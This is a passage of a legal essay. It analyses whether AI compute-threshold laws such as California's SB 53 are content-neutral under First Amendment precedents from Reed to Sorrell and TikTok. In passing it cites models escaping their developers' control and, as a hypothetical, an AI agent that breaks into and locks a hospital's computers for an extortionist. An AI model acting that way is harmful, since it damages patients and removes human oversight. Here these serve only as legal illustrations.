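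It is much easier to argue that a state cannot justify its threshold without referring to content. If the state says that large models could help people make biological weapons, it will have to explain to a judge that a model may give users information they didn't have, in a form they can follow. That explanation refers to the subject of the model's output and its effect on the reader. But a state that fears autonomous cyberattacks can justify its threshold without referring to either.

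The state's best reply is that the two phrases were meant as a single test. In Ward, Kennedy called disagreement with a message the principal inquiry, and one can read his sentence about justification as a way to detect that disagreement. If the government can explain a rule without mentioning content, it probably was not trying to suppress an idea. On this reading, a sincere fear of biological weapons would not make a compute threshold content-based, because the state would not be acting out of disagreement with a message.

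Some scholars describe the test in a way that helps the state. Armijo's *The Content-Discrimination Two-Step Post-Reed and Austin* (2022) says that at the second step a court asks whether the government adopted a neutral law because it disagreed with the speech. It treats asking whether the law's purpose and justification are content-based as the same question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court reaffirms broad prohibition on content-based speech restrictions* (2015), a law professor's blog post from the day of the ruling, treats disagreement with the speech and a content-based purpose and justification as separate grounds.

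The blog post is closer to Thomas's words. He joined the two phrases with "or", and elsewhere in the opinion he rejected the idea that only hostility to a viewpoint makes a law content-based. A ban on using loudspeaker trucks for political speech would be content-based even if it treated every party alike. It would be odd for a court to treat a topic as content when it appears in a statute's text, but to look only for disagreement with a message when the same topic appears in the statute's justification. The state could answer that later officials can misuse the text of a law in ways they cannot misuse old committee reports.

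### Possible reasons and actual reasons

The first of Thomas's two grounds also leaves open whether a law is neutral if any good justification for it avoids mentioning content, or whether a court must look at the justification the government actually had. For example, lawyers for the town that feared bomb-making instructions could give a neutral reason for the size limit in court, that small signs look tidier, even if nobody on the council had mentioned tidiness.

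A compute threshold would almost certainly count as content-neutral if a possible justification were enough. The state could point to models that escape their developers' control or attack computers on their own, and it would not matter how often legislators had talked about pathogens.

Thomas's wording gives this lenient reading some support, since a law that "cannot" be justified without reference to content sounds like one for which no neutral justification exists. O'Brien, the draft-card case, also supports it. In *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996), written long before she became a justice, Kagan observes that the O'Brien Court claimed not to care whether the government's asserted interest was its real one. There are also practical arguments for this reading. Armijo cites Palmer v. Thompson (1971), in which the Supreme Court noted that legislators have many motives and that a legislature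 could pass the same law again for better reasons.

But under the lenient reading, almost no law with neutral text would fail the second step, because a competent lawyer can think of a neutral reason for nearly any such law. The lenient reading also fits poorly with Ward. If one neutral reason had been enough, Kennedy could have stopped after accepting the city's concern about noise. Instead, he also examined sound quality and relied on evidence about how the city's technician behaved.

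Kagan argues that, despite what the justices said in O'Brien, the search for improper motives best explains First Amendment law. Judges can rarely prove why a legislature acted, so they rely instead on objective rules, such as the distinction between content-based and content-neutral laws. Her main example is R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul (1992). The city had banned "fighting words" (insults likely to provoke violence), but only if they concerned race, religion or a few other subjects. The Court struck down the ordinance, although all the justices agreed that the city could have banned all fighting words. That wider ban would have restricted more speech, so the amount of speech lost cannot explain the result. Kagan thinks the justices suspected the city of singling out ideas it disliked.

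Kagan's theory makes the government's actual reasons important, but fear of biological weapons is not necessarily an improper reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Nominee Elena Kagan*, which summarises her scholarship, lists favouring certain ideas, suppressing particular ideas and serving legislators' own interests among the motives she considers improper. Preventing an epidemic is none of these, so a developer who relied on Kagan would probably have to argue that the state's stated concern about pathogens concealed a different motive.

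A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *First Amendment — Freedom of Speech — Social Media — TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), takes a stricter view. It argues that the government's actual purpose is decisive, and that a content-based justification makes a neutral-looking law content-based even if the government also had a permissible purpose. It draws on religious freedom cases such as Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah (1993), in which the Supreme Court found that a Florida city's neutrally worded ordinances were meant to suppress Santeria animal sacrifices. On this view, a developer would not need to prove that the government was hostile to any idea.

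The comment cites a 2017 article by the law professor Genevieve Lakier, who described Reed as part of the rise of an "anticlassificatory" First Amendment. The term suits Reed's first step, which covers laws that sort speech by content, whatever the reason, better than its second, which concerns the reasons for a law. A compute threshold does not sort speech by content, so a developer challenging one needs the second step.

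Even if actual reasons control, a developer may struggle to prove them. Kendrick, in *Content Discrimination Revisited* (2012), found that the Supreme Court constantly looks for hidden discrimination by subject or viewpoint in neutral laws, but will not infer it without particular kinds of strong evidence. In a passage that Armijo quotes, she writes that the Court tends to give the government the benefit of the doubt when a law has both suspect and neutral justifications. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Faculty Q&A* with Kendrick compares this approach to equal protection law, under which a law that mentions race automatically gets strict scrutiny, but someone challenging a neutral law has to prove a discriminatory purpose.

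Kendrick wrote before Reed, but Thomas gave no sign that he wanted to lower the standard of proof. The actual-reasons reading therefore seems better, though a stray remark by one legislator should not be enough. Compute thresholds are unusual because their supporters have seldom hidden their concern about dangerous knowledge. They had no reason to hide it, since most people would think it justifies a law.

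### City of Austin and evidence of purpose

The Court returned to the subject in a dispute about billboards in Austin, Texas. The city banned new signs that advertised something located elsewhere and did not let owners convert existing ones to digital displays, but a shop could have a digital sign advertising itself. Reagan National, a billboard company, sued after the city refused it permits in 2017. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the distinction was content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which rule applied.

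The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning as too extreme in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin* (2022). Justice Sotomayor wrote that Austin considered a sign's message only to determine whether the sign was in the same place as the thing it advertised. The city distinguished signs by location and did not single out any topic.

Reed had said that a law can be content-based if it defines speech by its "function or purpose". Sotomayor explained that this stops a government from avoiding strict scrutiny by replacing an obvious subject, such as "political signs", with a proxy that achieves the same result, such as signs "designed to influence the outcome of an election". But not every distinction based on function is content-based, which should help California if a developer objects that SB 53 covers only models "designed for generality of output".

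A developer might also call 10^26 operations a proxy for models that can explain how to make weapons. But a count of operations matches those models too loosely to achieve the same result as a rule based on what they can explain. This poor fit helps a state argue that its text is neutral, though it would hurt the state under strict scrutiny. In Austin, however, the Court relied partly on a long national tradition of treating on-site and off-site signs differently. No AI law has a comparable tradition behind it, because the first American compute threshold dates from 2023.

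Sotomayor wrote that a restriction with neutral text may still be content-based if there is evidence that "an impermissible purpose or justification underpins" it. The trial judge had found no evidence that Austin's concern for safety and appearance was a pretext. The Fifth Circuit had not considered that question, so the justices ruled only on the text and sent the case back without expressing a view on pretext.

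That sentence fits the actual-reasons reading better than the lenient one, because a court needs evidence to find out which justification underpins a law, but not to imagine a possible one. Sotomayor did not say how much evidence is enough, or whether a reason can underpin a law when other reasons support it too. She wrote only that such a restriction "may be" content-based.

### The second step in the appeals courts

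The Eleventh Circuit gave motive little weight in a 2022 case about a Florida law that restricted how large social media companies moderate users' posts. The trial judge had held that statements by the bill's sponsors, and others made when the governor signed it, showed a viewpoint-based motive, and that this alone required strict scrutiny. The appeals court disagreed that motive was enough by itself, according to Armijo. But the state's reasons still counted against it when the court considered the interests behind the law, and the judges said Florida had no legitimate interest in levelling the expressive playing field. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court vacated the decision because the lower courts had not properly considered the law's full range of applications, so it is no longer binding.

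Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, a few speeches about biological weapons would not make a compute threshold content-based. But even under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to name an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech. Preventing autonomous cyberattacks would meet that requirement more easily than limiting what users might learn.

The D.C. Circuit came closer to treating a law as content-based because of its justification when it considered the federal TikTok law in 2024. The law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to the American market. As the Harvard comment recounts, Judge Ginsburg found the level of scrutiny a difficult question. The law did not target speech for its content, but the government justified it partly by citing China's ability to manipulate what users see. He assumed without deciding that strict scrutiny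 applied, but upheld the law. Chief Judge Srinivasan would have applied intermediate scrutiny, partly because the United States has long restricted foreign control of communications. The Supreme Court later upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, relying on Congress's separate concern about data collection.

The government's concern about content in the TikTok case was quite general, since it did not claim to know which messages China would promote. Lawmakers worried about biological weapons have a particular subject in mind, so a developer could argue that their justification refers to content more directly. A court that found it as hard as Judge Ginsburg did to decide which level of scrutiny applied could also assume that strict scrutiny did, but it could avoid deciding that way only if the threshold was likely to survive strict scrutiny.

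## Boos, McCullen and Humanitarian Law Project: harm that comes from what an audience learns

On the broader reading of Reed, a developer has to prove only that the state cannot justify its threshold without referring to content, and doesn't have to prove that the state is hostile to any idea. A court would then need to decide whether the justification "people might learn how to do this" refers to content.

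The Supreme Court has not answered that question for AI, but for decades it has distinguished between kinds of harm that speech can cause. Communicative harms happen only when an audience takes in what the speech says. Other harms, which the Court calls secondary effects, accompany speech but don't come from its message, such as traffic jams around a popular concert.

### Crime around adult cinemas

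In 1980 the mayor of Renton, a city of about 32,000 people near Seattle, suggested regulating adult cinemas, although the city had no such cinemas. The council held hearings and studied Seattle's experience. It then banned adult cinemas within 1,000 feet of homes, churches and parks, and within a mile of schools. It later cut the distance from schools to 1,000 feet. Two companies acquired two downtown cinemas inside the banned area, intending to show adult films, and sued.

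In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Renton v. Playtime Theatres, Inc.* (1986), Justice Rehnquist classified an ordinance restricting where adult cinemas could operate as content-neutral. The ordinance defined an adult cinema by its emphasis on "specified sexual activities", so an official had to know what was on the screen to enforce it. But the trial judge had found that the city council's "predominate" concern was the cinemas' secondary effects on crime, shops and property values, which the city wanted to protect against. Rehnquist also quoted Justice Powell's earlier remark that a city hostile to the message would have tried to close such cinemas or limit their number, instead of restricting their location.

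The Ninth Circuit had thought the ordinance would be invalid if a wish to restrict speech was "a motivating factor", however small. Rehnquist rejected that test, citing the Court's refusal in O'Brien to guess at legislators' motives. He also let Renton rely on Seattle's studies instead of doing its own. That would help a state that based a compute threshold on other people's research.

The state could argue that a biological attack is a secondary effect of AI, since Renton was also worried about crime, but the crime Renton feared did not depend on what the audience learned from the films. The council thought that an adult cinema would harm the surrounding neighborhood. If it had feared that the films would teach viewers to pick locks, the resulting burglaries would also have been crimes, but the films' content would have caused them.

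Renton may not apply far beyond its facts anyway. Rehnquist wrote that the Court had accepted this approach "at least with respect to businesses that purvey sexually explicit materials", and he quoted an earlier opinion that gave such material less weight than political debate. The approach may therefore not extend to a general-purpose model, which also produces text on subjects such as politics and medicine.

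### Embassies and abortion clinics

A law in Washington, D.C., banned signs within 500 feet of a foreign embassy if they tended to bring that country's government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". Its defenders, relying on Renton, said the law was meant to fulfill the United States' duty under international law to shield diplomats from speech that offended their dignity, and that this was a secondary effect.

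In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the sign ban by five votes to three. Justice O'Connor wrote that secondary effects happen to be associated with a type of speech but have nothing to do with its content. But the only reason for the ban was the signs' emotional impact on people who read them. She added that Renton's ordinance would also have been content-based if the city had wanted to protect viewers from psychological damage from the films.

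Only two other justices joined that part of O'Connor's opinion. Justices Brennan and Marshall wrote separately, but according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, they agreed that secondary effects cannot include listeners' reactions, which made a majority of five on the point. Brennan also thought a law's classification should never depend on which effects the government said it was aiming at.

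In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a full majority of the U.S. Supreme Court adopted O'Connor's distinction. Massachusetts had made it a crime to stand on a public pavement within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic, with exceptions for patients, staff and passers-by. Eleanor McCullen used to stand outside a Boston clinic and offer women leaflets and information about alternatives to abortion. She and others argued that the law singled out speech about abortion because the zones existed only around abortion clinics.

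Chief Justice Roberts held that the law was content-neutral. Whether McCullen broke it depended on where she stood, and she could break it without speaking. The state wanted to keep people safe and entrances clear, and a crowd can block an entrance whether or not it is protesting. The law affected speech about abortion more than other speech because the crowding and violence had occurred at abortion clinics. Roberts saw no reason to make a state regulate places that had no such problem. A state could use the same reasoning to explain why its compute threshold covers AI models but not equally large weather simulations.

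Roberts then explained that the law would have been content-based if Massachusetts had been concerned with "the direct impact of speech on its audience" or "listeners' reactions to speech", for example if it had wanted to spare patients offence or discomfort. But the problems the state described would have arisen even if nobody reacted to anything the protesters said.

Massachusetts still lost, because the law failed intermediate scrutiny. A police captain had told legislators that a fixed zone would make his officers' job easier, but Roberts held that convenience was not enough. The state had to show that measures that burdened much less speech would fail, and it could not point to a single prosecution of anyone outside a clinic since the 1990s. Compute thresholds are popular partly because operations are easier to measure than dangerous abilities. McCullen suggests that ease of measurement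 would not save a threshold that burdened substantially more speech than necessary, even if a court classified it as neutral.

Under the reasoning in McCullen, a rough test for any harm is whether it would remain if nobody took in the speech. A blocked door would still be blocked, whereas instructions for making a pathogen would hurt nobody if nobody read them.

The state could fairly object that Boos and McCullen concerned the audience's feelings, and that a person who studies laboratory instructions and uses them months later is not reacting as an insulted diplomat does. But Roberts's phrase about direct impact is not limited to feelings, and instructions affect their audience mainly by teaching. In Humanitarian Law Project, four years before McCullen, the Court also treated a ban on teaching certain skills as content-based.

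### Training for terrorist groups

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign group that the State Department has designated as a terrorist organisation. When the Supreme Court considered the law in 2010, the maximum penalty was 15 years in prison, or life if someone died as a result. Support includes money, weapons, explosives, training and expert advice. Congress defined training as teaching meant to impart "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice as advice derived from "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge".

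The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organisation, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations for relief. The PKK did political and humanitarian work, but its insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people, according to the government's evidence. The Project, two individuals and several Tamil groups sued in 1998 because they feared prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice defended the statute as a regulation of conduct "without regard to its expressive content", which would have made the statute subject to intermediate scrutiny.

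Roberts rejected that defence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to speak to the PKK, and whether they legally could "depends on what they say". Teaching the group how to petition the United Nations would be a crime because the lesson drew on specialised knowledge, but a talk that conveyed only general knowledge would be legal. Roberts compared the case to *Cohen v. California* (1971), where the state had punished a man under a law against disturbing the peace for an offensive slogan on his jacket. Both laws mostly regulated conduct, but in each case the law applied to the speaker because of the message. The Supreme Court relied on both cases when it ruled for the counsellor in *Chiles*.

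Cole (2013), who represented the plaintiffs, notes that the justices were unanimous on this point, which had been the central dispute in the briefs. Yet his clients lost six to three. Roberts applied what he called a more demanding standard than O'Brien's, and in McCullen he described it as strict scrutiny. He accepted Congress's finding that any contribution to such groups helps them commit violence, because it frees up resources and lends them legitimacy. He also thought it "wholly foreseeable" that the PKK could use lessons in international law in a broader strategy to threaten, manipulate and disrupt.

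Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project is the Supreme Court's closest precedent on dangerous instruction, and the government won. The teaching in that case was peaceful, so a law against training terrorists to grow a pathogen should be easier to defend. But Chief Justice Roberts stressed that the statute covered little speech, because it applied only to speech directed to, controlled by or coordinated with groups that the speaker knew to be terrorist organisations. Anyone could still publish independently. A company that releases a chatbot to the public is not coordinating with terrorists, and hardly any of its customers are terrorists.

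Roberts also deferred to Congress and the executive on the facts, because judges lack expertise in national security and foreign affairs, where concrete evidence is often hard to get. A state legislature could not count on the same deference, since foreign affairs are not its responsibility.

Roberts's discussion of Congress's aims is the most useful part of the opinion for a developer. The U.S. Supreme Court found that Congress had not tried to suppress ideas or opinions, and everyone in the case agreed that fighting terrorism was an urgent objective, but the ban was still content-based. A court may therefore uphold a ban on teaching something because there is good reason to fear how listeners will use it, but that reason does not make the ban content-neutral.

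### Volokh on laws that apply because of what speech teaches

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had argued for much the same rule before the Court decided Holder. In *Speech as Conduct*, Volokh (2004) criticises the idea that the government may punish speech as conduct when it objects to what the speech communicates. He later published excerpts on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. One of them, *Laws of General Applicability, Content-Based as Applied and Content-Neutral as Applied*, uses the term "content-based as applied" for a law that covers all sorts of conduct but applies to a particular speaker because of the content of his speech.

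Volokh illustrates the idea with the Espionage Act, under which the government prosecuted opponents of the First World War for obstructing military recruitment. He thinks the government could punish someone for burning down a recruiting office, and perhaps for using a bullhorn outside its windows, since the noise would disrupt the office whatever the person shouted. But leaflets that persuaded men not to enlist would interfere with recruitment only through their content, and a modern court would overturn a conviction for handing them out.

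A ban on aiding and abetting crime works the same way when a prosecutor applies it to a book about how to commit one. Lawmakers probably had getaway drivers in mind, not books. Volokh still considers the law content-based in that application, which he says counts against theories such as Kagan's that focus mainly on improper motives. On the day of the Holder ruling, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Speech and Generally Applicable Statutes* (2010) welcomed the Court's refusal to treat such laws leniently and gave crime manuals as its first example.

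Volokh would not protect every such manual. In a separate article, *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), he would generally protect information useful to criminals because it is usually useful to law-abiding people too. He would make an exception for information that could cause extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also had lawful uses. On this approach, the danger of a pathogen helps to justify a law restricting speech about it but does not make the law content-neutral.

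### Is fear of misuse a reference to content?

A developer could combine these rulings into a fairly strong argument that a compute threshold is not content-neutral if the state defends it by saying that large models could help people make biological weapons. A model's answer about such weapons does harm only if a reader understands it and acts on it, whereas an equally long answer about growing roses would hurt nobody. The danger therefore comes from the words' impact on a reader, and under Boos and McCullen a law concerned with that impact is not neutral. Under Holder, an urgent purpose and a lack of hostility to any idea do not change that classification. Reed's second step extends the inquiry to the reasons behind a law with neutral text.

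This argument seems right about the state's reason, but it is less clear how much that reason matters when the rule never mentions the subject.

The state's best reply is that its threshold restricts no particular statement. The plaintiffs in *Holder* could have complied with the law by teaching something else, but a developer cannot avoid a compute threshold by training its model to refuse every question about biology. TikTok likewise could not avoid the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) by changing its speech, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated that as confirming that the law's text was neutral. The Court contrasted that law with the one in *Holder*, which it described as regulating speech by its function or purpose.

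Volokh's test also gives the state some support here. He calls a law content-based as applied when the content of speech triggers it, and only the number of operations and the type of model trigger a compute threshold. The threshold resembles his example of a law against noise above ninety decibels. But Volokh also writes that laws that are content-based as applied apply to speech "precisely because of the harms that supposedly flow from the content". A threshold meant to keep people from learning about weapons is aimed at harms of that kind, unlike a noise law. Volokh was writing about laws that cover both speech and other conduct, and his test does not settle whether the trigger or the type of harm should control when the two conflict.

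The TikTok opinion does not settle the question for the state either, because after finding the text neutral, the justices also asked whether the government's justification was neutral. The state's reply that a threshold restricts no particular statement shows that the threshold is not content-based under Reed's first step and distinguishes it from the ban in Holder. But the reply does not rebut a developer who relies on the second step, since that developer has already conceded that the text is neutral.

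The state would also struggle to show that its restriction is neutral by saying that its real target is the later crime of releasing a pathogen, not knowledge about pathogens. The government could have said the same in Holder, where it wanted to stop bombings and had no objection to international law as a subject. The Espionage Act was likewise meant to keep the army supplied with recruits. Governments usually restrict dangerous speech to prevent something that happens afterwards, so if a later crime made a restriction neutral, very few such restrictions would be content-based. The word "direct" in McCullen's phrase does fit less well when a criminal has to act between the speech and the harm. But that also makes the state's case for restricting the speech less direct, and the state could punish the criminal instead.

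The state's remaining reply is that some models could do harm without teaching anyone anything, for instance by shutting down a power station. Under McCullen's reasoning, that concern is as content-neutral as a concern about blocked clinic doors. Unlike the argument about later crimes, this reply succeeds, but it covers only some of what lawmakers usually fear.

### A pathogen and a hospital network

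Suppose a man with some laboratory training wants to start an epidemic. He asks a model for help over several weeks, and it explains what to do and why his earlier attempts failed. He buys the equipment and does all the work himself, so the model contributes only knowledge. If he had misunderstood or ignored the explanations, they would have caused no harm.

Suppose a woman wants to extort money from a hospital. She tells an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, to lock the hospital out of its computers. The agent finds a way in and locks the computers while she is asleep. She learns nothing about computer security and doesn't need to. She uses words to instruct the agent, but the damage to the hospital doesn't depend on the agent telling her or anyone else anything.

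It would be easy to conclude that biological risks are communicative and cyber risks are not, but either kind can arise in both ways:

| | The model explains and a person acts | The model acts through other machines |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | A person follows the model's laboratory advice | The model sends orders directly to automated laboratory equipment |
| Cyberattack | A person learns of a weakness from the model and breaks in | An AI agent breaks in by itself |
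| Does the harm depend on a reader? | Yes | No |

A program that the model writes and a person runs without reading falls between these two columns. The Second Circuit's reasoning about DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, suggests that a state could regulate such a program for what it makes a computer do. If the same person studied the program to learn how the attack worked, the state would have a weaker case for objecting to what she learned.

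A count of training operations cannot separate these cases, because greater general ability may make a model better at both explaining and acting. The distinction has to rest on the state's reasons for the law, which may be vague. A legislator who says only that she is worried about "AI-enabled cyberattacks" could mean models that teach people to carry out attacks, models that carry them out themselves, or both.

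## Turner and Sorrell: how courts find a law's purpose

A legislator might support a compute threshold because a chatbot could explain how to grow a pathogen. That reason refers to content, but it is harder to show that the legislature as a whole had it. Members may vote for the same bill for different reasons, and most never explain their votes.

### Three speeches about draft cards

In 1965, Congress amended the draft law to punish people who knowingly destroyed or mutilated a draft card. A regulation already required men to keep their cards with them at all times, and wilfully breaking it was a crime. David O'Brien burned his card in 1966. The First Circuit held the amendment unconstitutional because it thought the amendment did nothing except single out protesters. O'Brien argued that Congress had wanted to suppress speech, relying mainly on statements by one senator and two congressmen,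 the only members who had discussed the substance of the amendment in debate.

In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), Chief Justice Warren, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, refused to strike down the law on that basis. He called inquiries into congressional motives "a hazardous matter" because one member's reason for making a speech may not be the reason that scores of others voted for the bill. The House had passed this one by 393 votes to 1. Judges do consult legislators' statements to interpret a statute, but Warren thought the stakes too high for guesswork when a court might strike the statute down. He added that Congress could pass the same law again after a legislator made a "wiser" speech about it.

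If a court struck down a state's compute threshold because of legislators' speeches about biological weapons, the legislature could easily adopt the same number a year later after speeches about models that escape their developers' control. Warren's point has less force when the legislature has written its reasons into the statute, because members would then have to vote for new stated reasons as well as make different speeches.

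Warren added that a court examining Congress's purpose would also have to consider the "more authoritative" reports of the Armed Services Committees, which he reprinted in an appendix. The Senate committee complained of "dissident persons who disapprove of national policy", and the House committee of people who encouraged others to defy the government. Warren concluded that both committees were worried about disruption to the draft. His reading was generous, because the committees mentioned threats to national security and to raising armies but didn't explain what harm a missing card would do. Warren supplied most of the explanation himself, noting, for example, that the card proved a man had registered and gave him his draft board's address. Karst, in *O'Brien, United States v. 391 U.S. 367 (1968)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, writes that the legislative history made clear that Congress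 was aiming at antiwar protest.

### A flag law that mentioned no message

As the U.S. Supreme Court recalled in Reed, the flag-burning law in United States v. Eichman (1990) failed despite its neutral text because the government's "asserted interest" was related to suppressing expression. The word "asserted" helps reconcile Eichman with O'Brien. The government had told the justices what interest the law served, so they did not have to guess at anyone's private motives. O'Brien stops courts from striking down a law over a few legislators' suspected motives, but not from examining the interest the government relies on.

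The Harvard comment on the TikTok ruling, *First Amendment — Freedom of Speech — Social Media — TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, points out that the Court in Eichman also acknowledged a legitimate interest unrelated to speech, but still struck down the law.

### Must-carry and the praise for local news

By 1992 more than 60 per cent of American households with a television subscribed to cable, and most cable companies had a local monopoly. Congress found that these companies had a financial reason to drop local broadcast stations, which competed with them for advertising. After three years of hearings, it passed a law over the president's veto that made cable companies carry local stations. A system with more than 12 channels and more than 300 subscribers had to set aside up to a third of its channels for commercial broadcasters and also carry local public stations.

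Congress wrote its reasons into the law. Most concerned economics, but some praised what the stations showed. Congress called the stations "an important source of local news and public affairs programming" and found that public television helped to educate citizens. Cable companies and cable channels sued, arguing that Congress had adopted these "must-carry" rules to promote the kind of speech it liked.

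In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), Justice Kennedy wrote for five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that the rules were content-neutral. Citing *Eichman*, he said a law with neutral text may still be content-based if its "manifest purpose" is to regulate speech because of its message. But he found that Congress's "overriding objective" was to preserve free television for the 40 per cent of Americans without cable.

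Kennedy relied largely on how the rules worked. A full-power local station qualified whatever it broadcast, in English or Spanish, religious or secular, and a cable company could not reduce its obligations by changing its own programmes. The rules were also a poor way to promote educational television, because a company might have to drop an educational cable channel to make room for a station that showed hardly any educational programmes. He thought Congress had praised local stations only to explain why they were worth saving, not because it considered them better than cable channels. He dismissed the challengers' theory as "little more than speculation".

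Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, drew the opposite conclusion from the same findings. Congress rarely enacts its reasons, she wrote, so when it does, a court can fairly assume that they are the real ones. In her view, the findings explained Congress's controversial decision to prefer broadcasters to cable channels, since it hardly needed them to prove that broadcast television had some value. They justified that preference partly by what broadcasters said. She also cited provisions that told the Federal Communications Commission to consider local news coverage when deciding which stations qualified in a particular market. Neither Congress's good intentions nor its neutral reasons changed her conclusion. She wrote that the Court had never held that a permissible justification makes it less improper to rely partly on an impermissible one.

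O'Connor wrote that a law is not content-based merely because someone could justify it by reference to content, or because some legislators voted for it for content-based reasons. She objected when such a justification "appears on the statute's face". A developer challenging a compute threshold would therefore struggle to win, even under her approach, if its only evidence were speeches and hearing transcripts in which supporters mentioned pathogens.

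The precedents she cited also help a developer less than her wording suggests. In one, Arkansas exempted religious, professional, trade and sports magazines from its sales tax, and the others involved laws that also treated speech differently according to its subject. These laws would fail at Reed's first step, so they don't prove that one content-based reason is enough to condemn a law with neutral text.

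The Harvard comment argues that the justices in Turner disagreed only about whether a content-based purpose existed, and that all of them would have applied strict scrutiny if they had found one. This is a fair account of O'Connor's opinion but a doubtful one of Kennedy's. If any content-based purpose had been enough to trigger strict scrutiny, he would have had no reason to ask which objective was "overriding".

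Suppose a state enacted a compute threshold with findings that large models could teach people to make pathogens and could escape human control. Kennedy's approach would help the state in one respect, because the threshold would cover a large model even if it refused every question about biology. But the findings about local news in Turner only praised speech that Congress wanted to preserve, and the economic findings were enough to explain the must-carry rules. A finding about pathogens would describe a harm that the legislature wanted to prevent, so a judge could not easily treat it as a passing remark.

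The Court classified the must-carry rules as neutral but sent the case back to the trial court. Four justices said the government still had to show that the danger to broadcasters was real and that the rules would reduce it.

### Laws that reach only a few speakers

The cable companies also objected that Congress had favoured one group of speakers over another. Kennedy replied that favouring some speakers calls for strict scrutiny only when it reflects a preference about content, a rule Thomas later repeated in Reed. Kennedy took the rule from Buckley v. Valeo (1976), in which the Court struck down a $1,000 annual limit on what an individual could spend to support or oppose a federal candidate. The government had wanted to equalise people's influence on elections. Kennedy wrote that it would have had no reason to do so unless it was concerned about the effect of what wealthy people said.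 Congress, by contrast, had favoured broadcasters because it believed they were in economic danger.

SB 53's heavier duties depend on a revenue test as well as on compute, and the revenue test probably satisfies Kennedy's rule. A small company's model could explain just as much about pathogens as a large company's model trained with the same compute. A legislature that cared only about what models could explain would have no reason to exempt the small company, so the exemption is some evidence that California also considered costs.

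The compute test is more vulnerable. If a state burdens the developers of the largest models because those models can explain more, its choice of speakers depends on what they can say. Kennedy described the forbidden preference as favouring the substance of some speakers' messages, or as "aversion to what the disfavored speakers have to say". A state could answer that it objects to almost nothing a large model produces. But Kennedy also used the broader phrase "content preference", and a developer would argue that wanting to keep one subject out of a model's answers fits that phrase.

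A developer has another argument that requires no evidence about legislators' reasons. In Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), the paper and ink tax case, the Court applied strict scrutiny without any evidence of an illicit motive. The Court explained in Turner that it did so because the tax applied only to the press and, in practice, to only a few newspapers. Kennedy wrote that the structure of the Minnesota tax, like that of the Arkansas one, raised suspicions that the state wanted to suppress certain ideas. In Grosjean v. American Press Co. (1936), the Court had struck down a Louisiana tax on publications with a weekly circulation above 20,000, which covered 13 of the state's roughly 135 newspapers.

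A threshold of 10^26 operations combined with a revenue test looks a lot like Louisiana's circulation limit, because it exempts nearly everyone and covers the few companies whose products reach the most people. The must-carry rules escaped strict scrutiny partly because they covered almost every cable system in the country, and a state could not make a similar argument for its threshold.

The state would have to rely on Kennedy's other answer, that Congress may treat a medium differently because of its "special characteristics". A cable company controls the wire into a subscriber's home and can shut out a rival station, which a newspaper cannot do to other newspapers. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court accepted a similar justification for a law that named a single company, which was that a foreign adversary could use its control of the app to collect data on 170 million Americans. A compute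 threshold is therefore not unconstitutional merely because it covers few companies.

Neither of those characteristics had anything to do with what anyone said. The same would be true of a model's ability to break into computers without human help, so a state could cite that ability to explain why it regulates only the most capable models. If the state instead cited a model's ability to explain how to make weapons, that characteristic would concern content, and the state could hardly use it to show that its choice of companies was neutral.

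### Vermont's findings about drug salespeople

Drug companies send representatives, known as detailers, to persuade doctors to prescribe brand-name drugs. A detailer is more effective if she knows what a doctor already prescribes. Pharmacies have that information, and many sold it to data companies, which leased reports based on it to the drug companies. In 2007 Vermont barred pharmacies from selling these prescribing records or letting anyone use them for marketing, and barred drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. The law made exceptions for uses such as health research. The state could also use the records when it encouraged doctors to prescribe cheaper drugs.

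The Vermont legislature gave its reasons in unusual detail. It found that drug marketing often worked against the state's aims, and that heavy spending by brand-name companies made debate about medicines "frequently one-sided". It found that doctors had little time for research and were making decisions based on "incomplete and biased information". It also found that sales visits raised the cost of health care and that a few doctors felt harassed.

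Data companies and drug manufacturers sued and won 6–3 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Justice Kennedy, again writing for the majority, held that the law was content-based on its face because it restricted marketing, particularly by drug manufacturers. He then used the legislature's findings to remove "any doubt". The legislature had declared that it wanted to make detailers less effective because their message conflicted with its own, so he concluded that the law targeted a viewpoint.

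Kennedy cited O'Brien for the principle that a law's "inevitable effect" can make it unconstitutional, and added that a court may also consider a statute's stated purposes. O'Brien is an odd authority for the second point, since Warren had said that legislative purpose was irrelevant in the cases he was describing. The two opinions are still fairly easy to reconcile, because a court can read a statute's enacted findings without guessing at the motives behind a few legislators' speeches.

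Vermont also offered a neutral reason, doctors' privacy. Kennedy was not persuaded, because pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone for almost any purpose except marketing. A state defending a compute threshold could make a similar mistake. If it said it was worried about models escaping human control, but the statute only required developers to test whether their models could explain how to make a pathogen, a judge would probably doubt that reason.

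Kennedy imagined a government that tries to frustrate an upcoming demonstration by requiring two years' notice for every parade permit. The rule would apply equally to all marchers, but he wrote that its "purpose to suppress speech and its unjustified burdens on expression" would make it unconstitutional.

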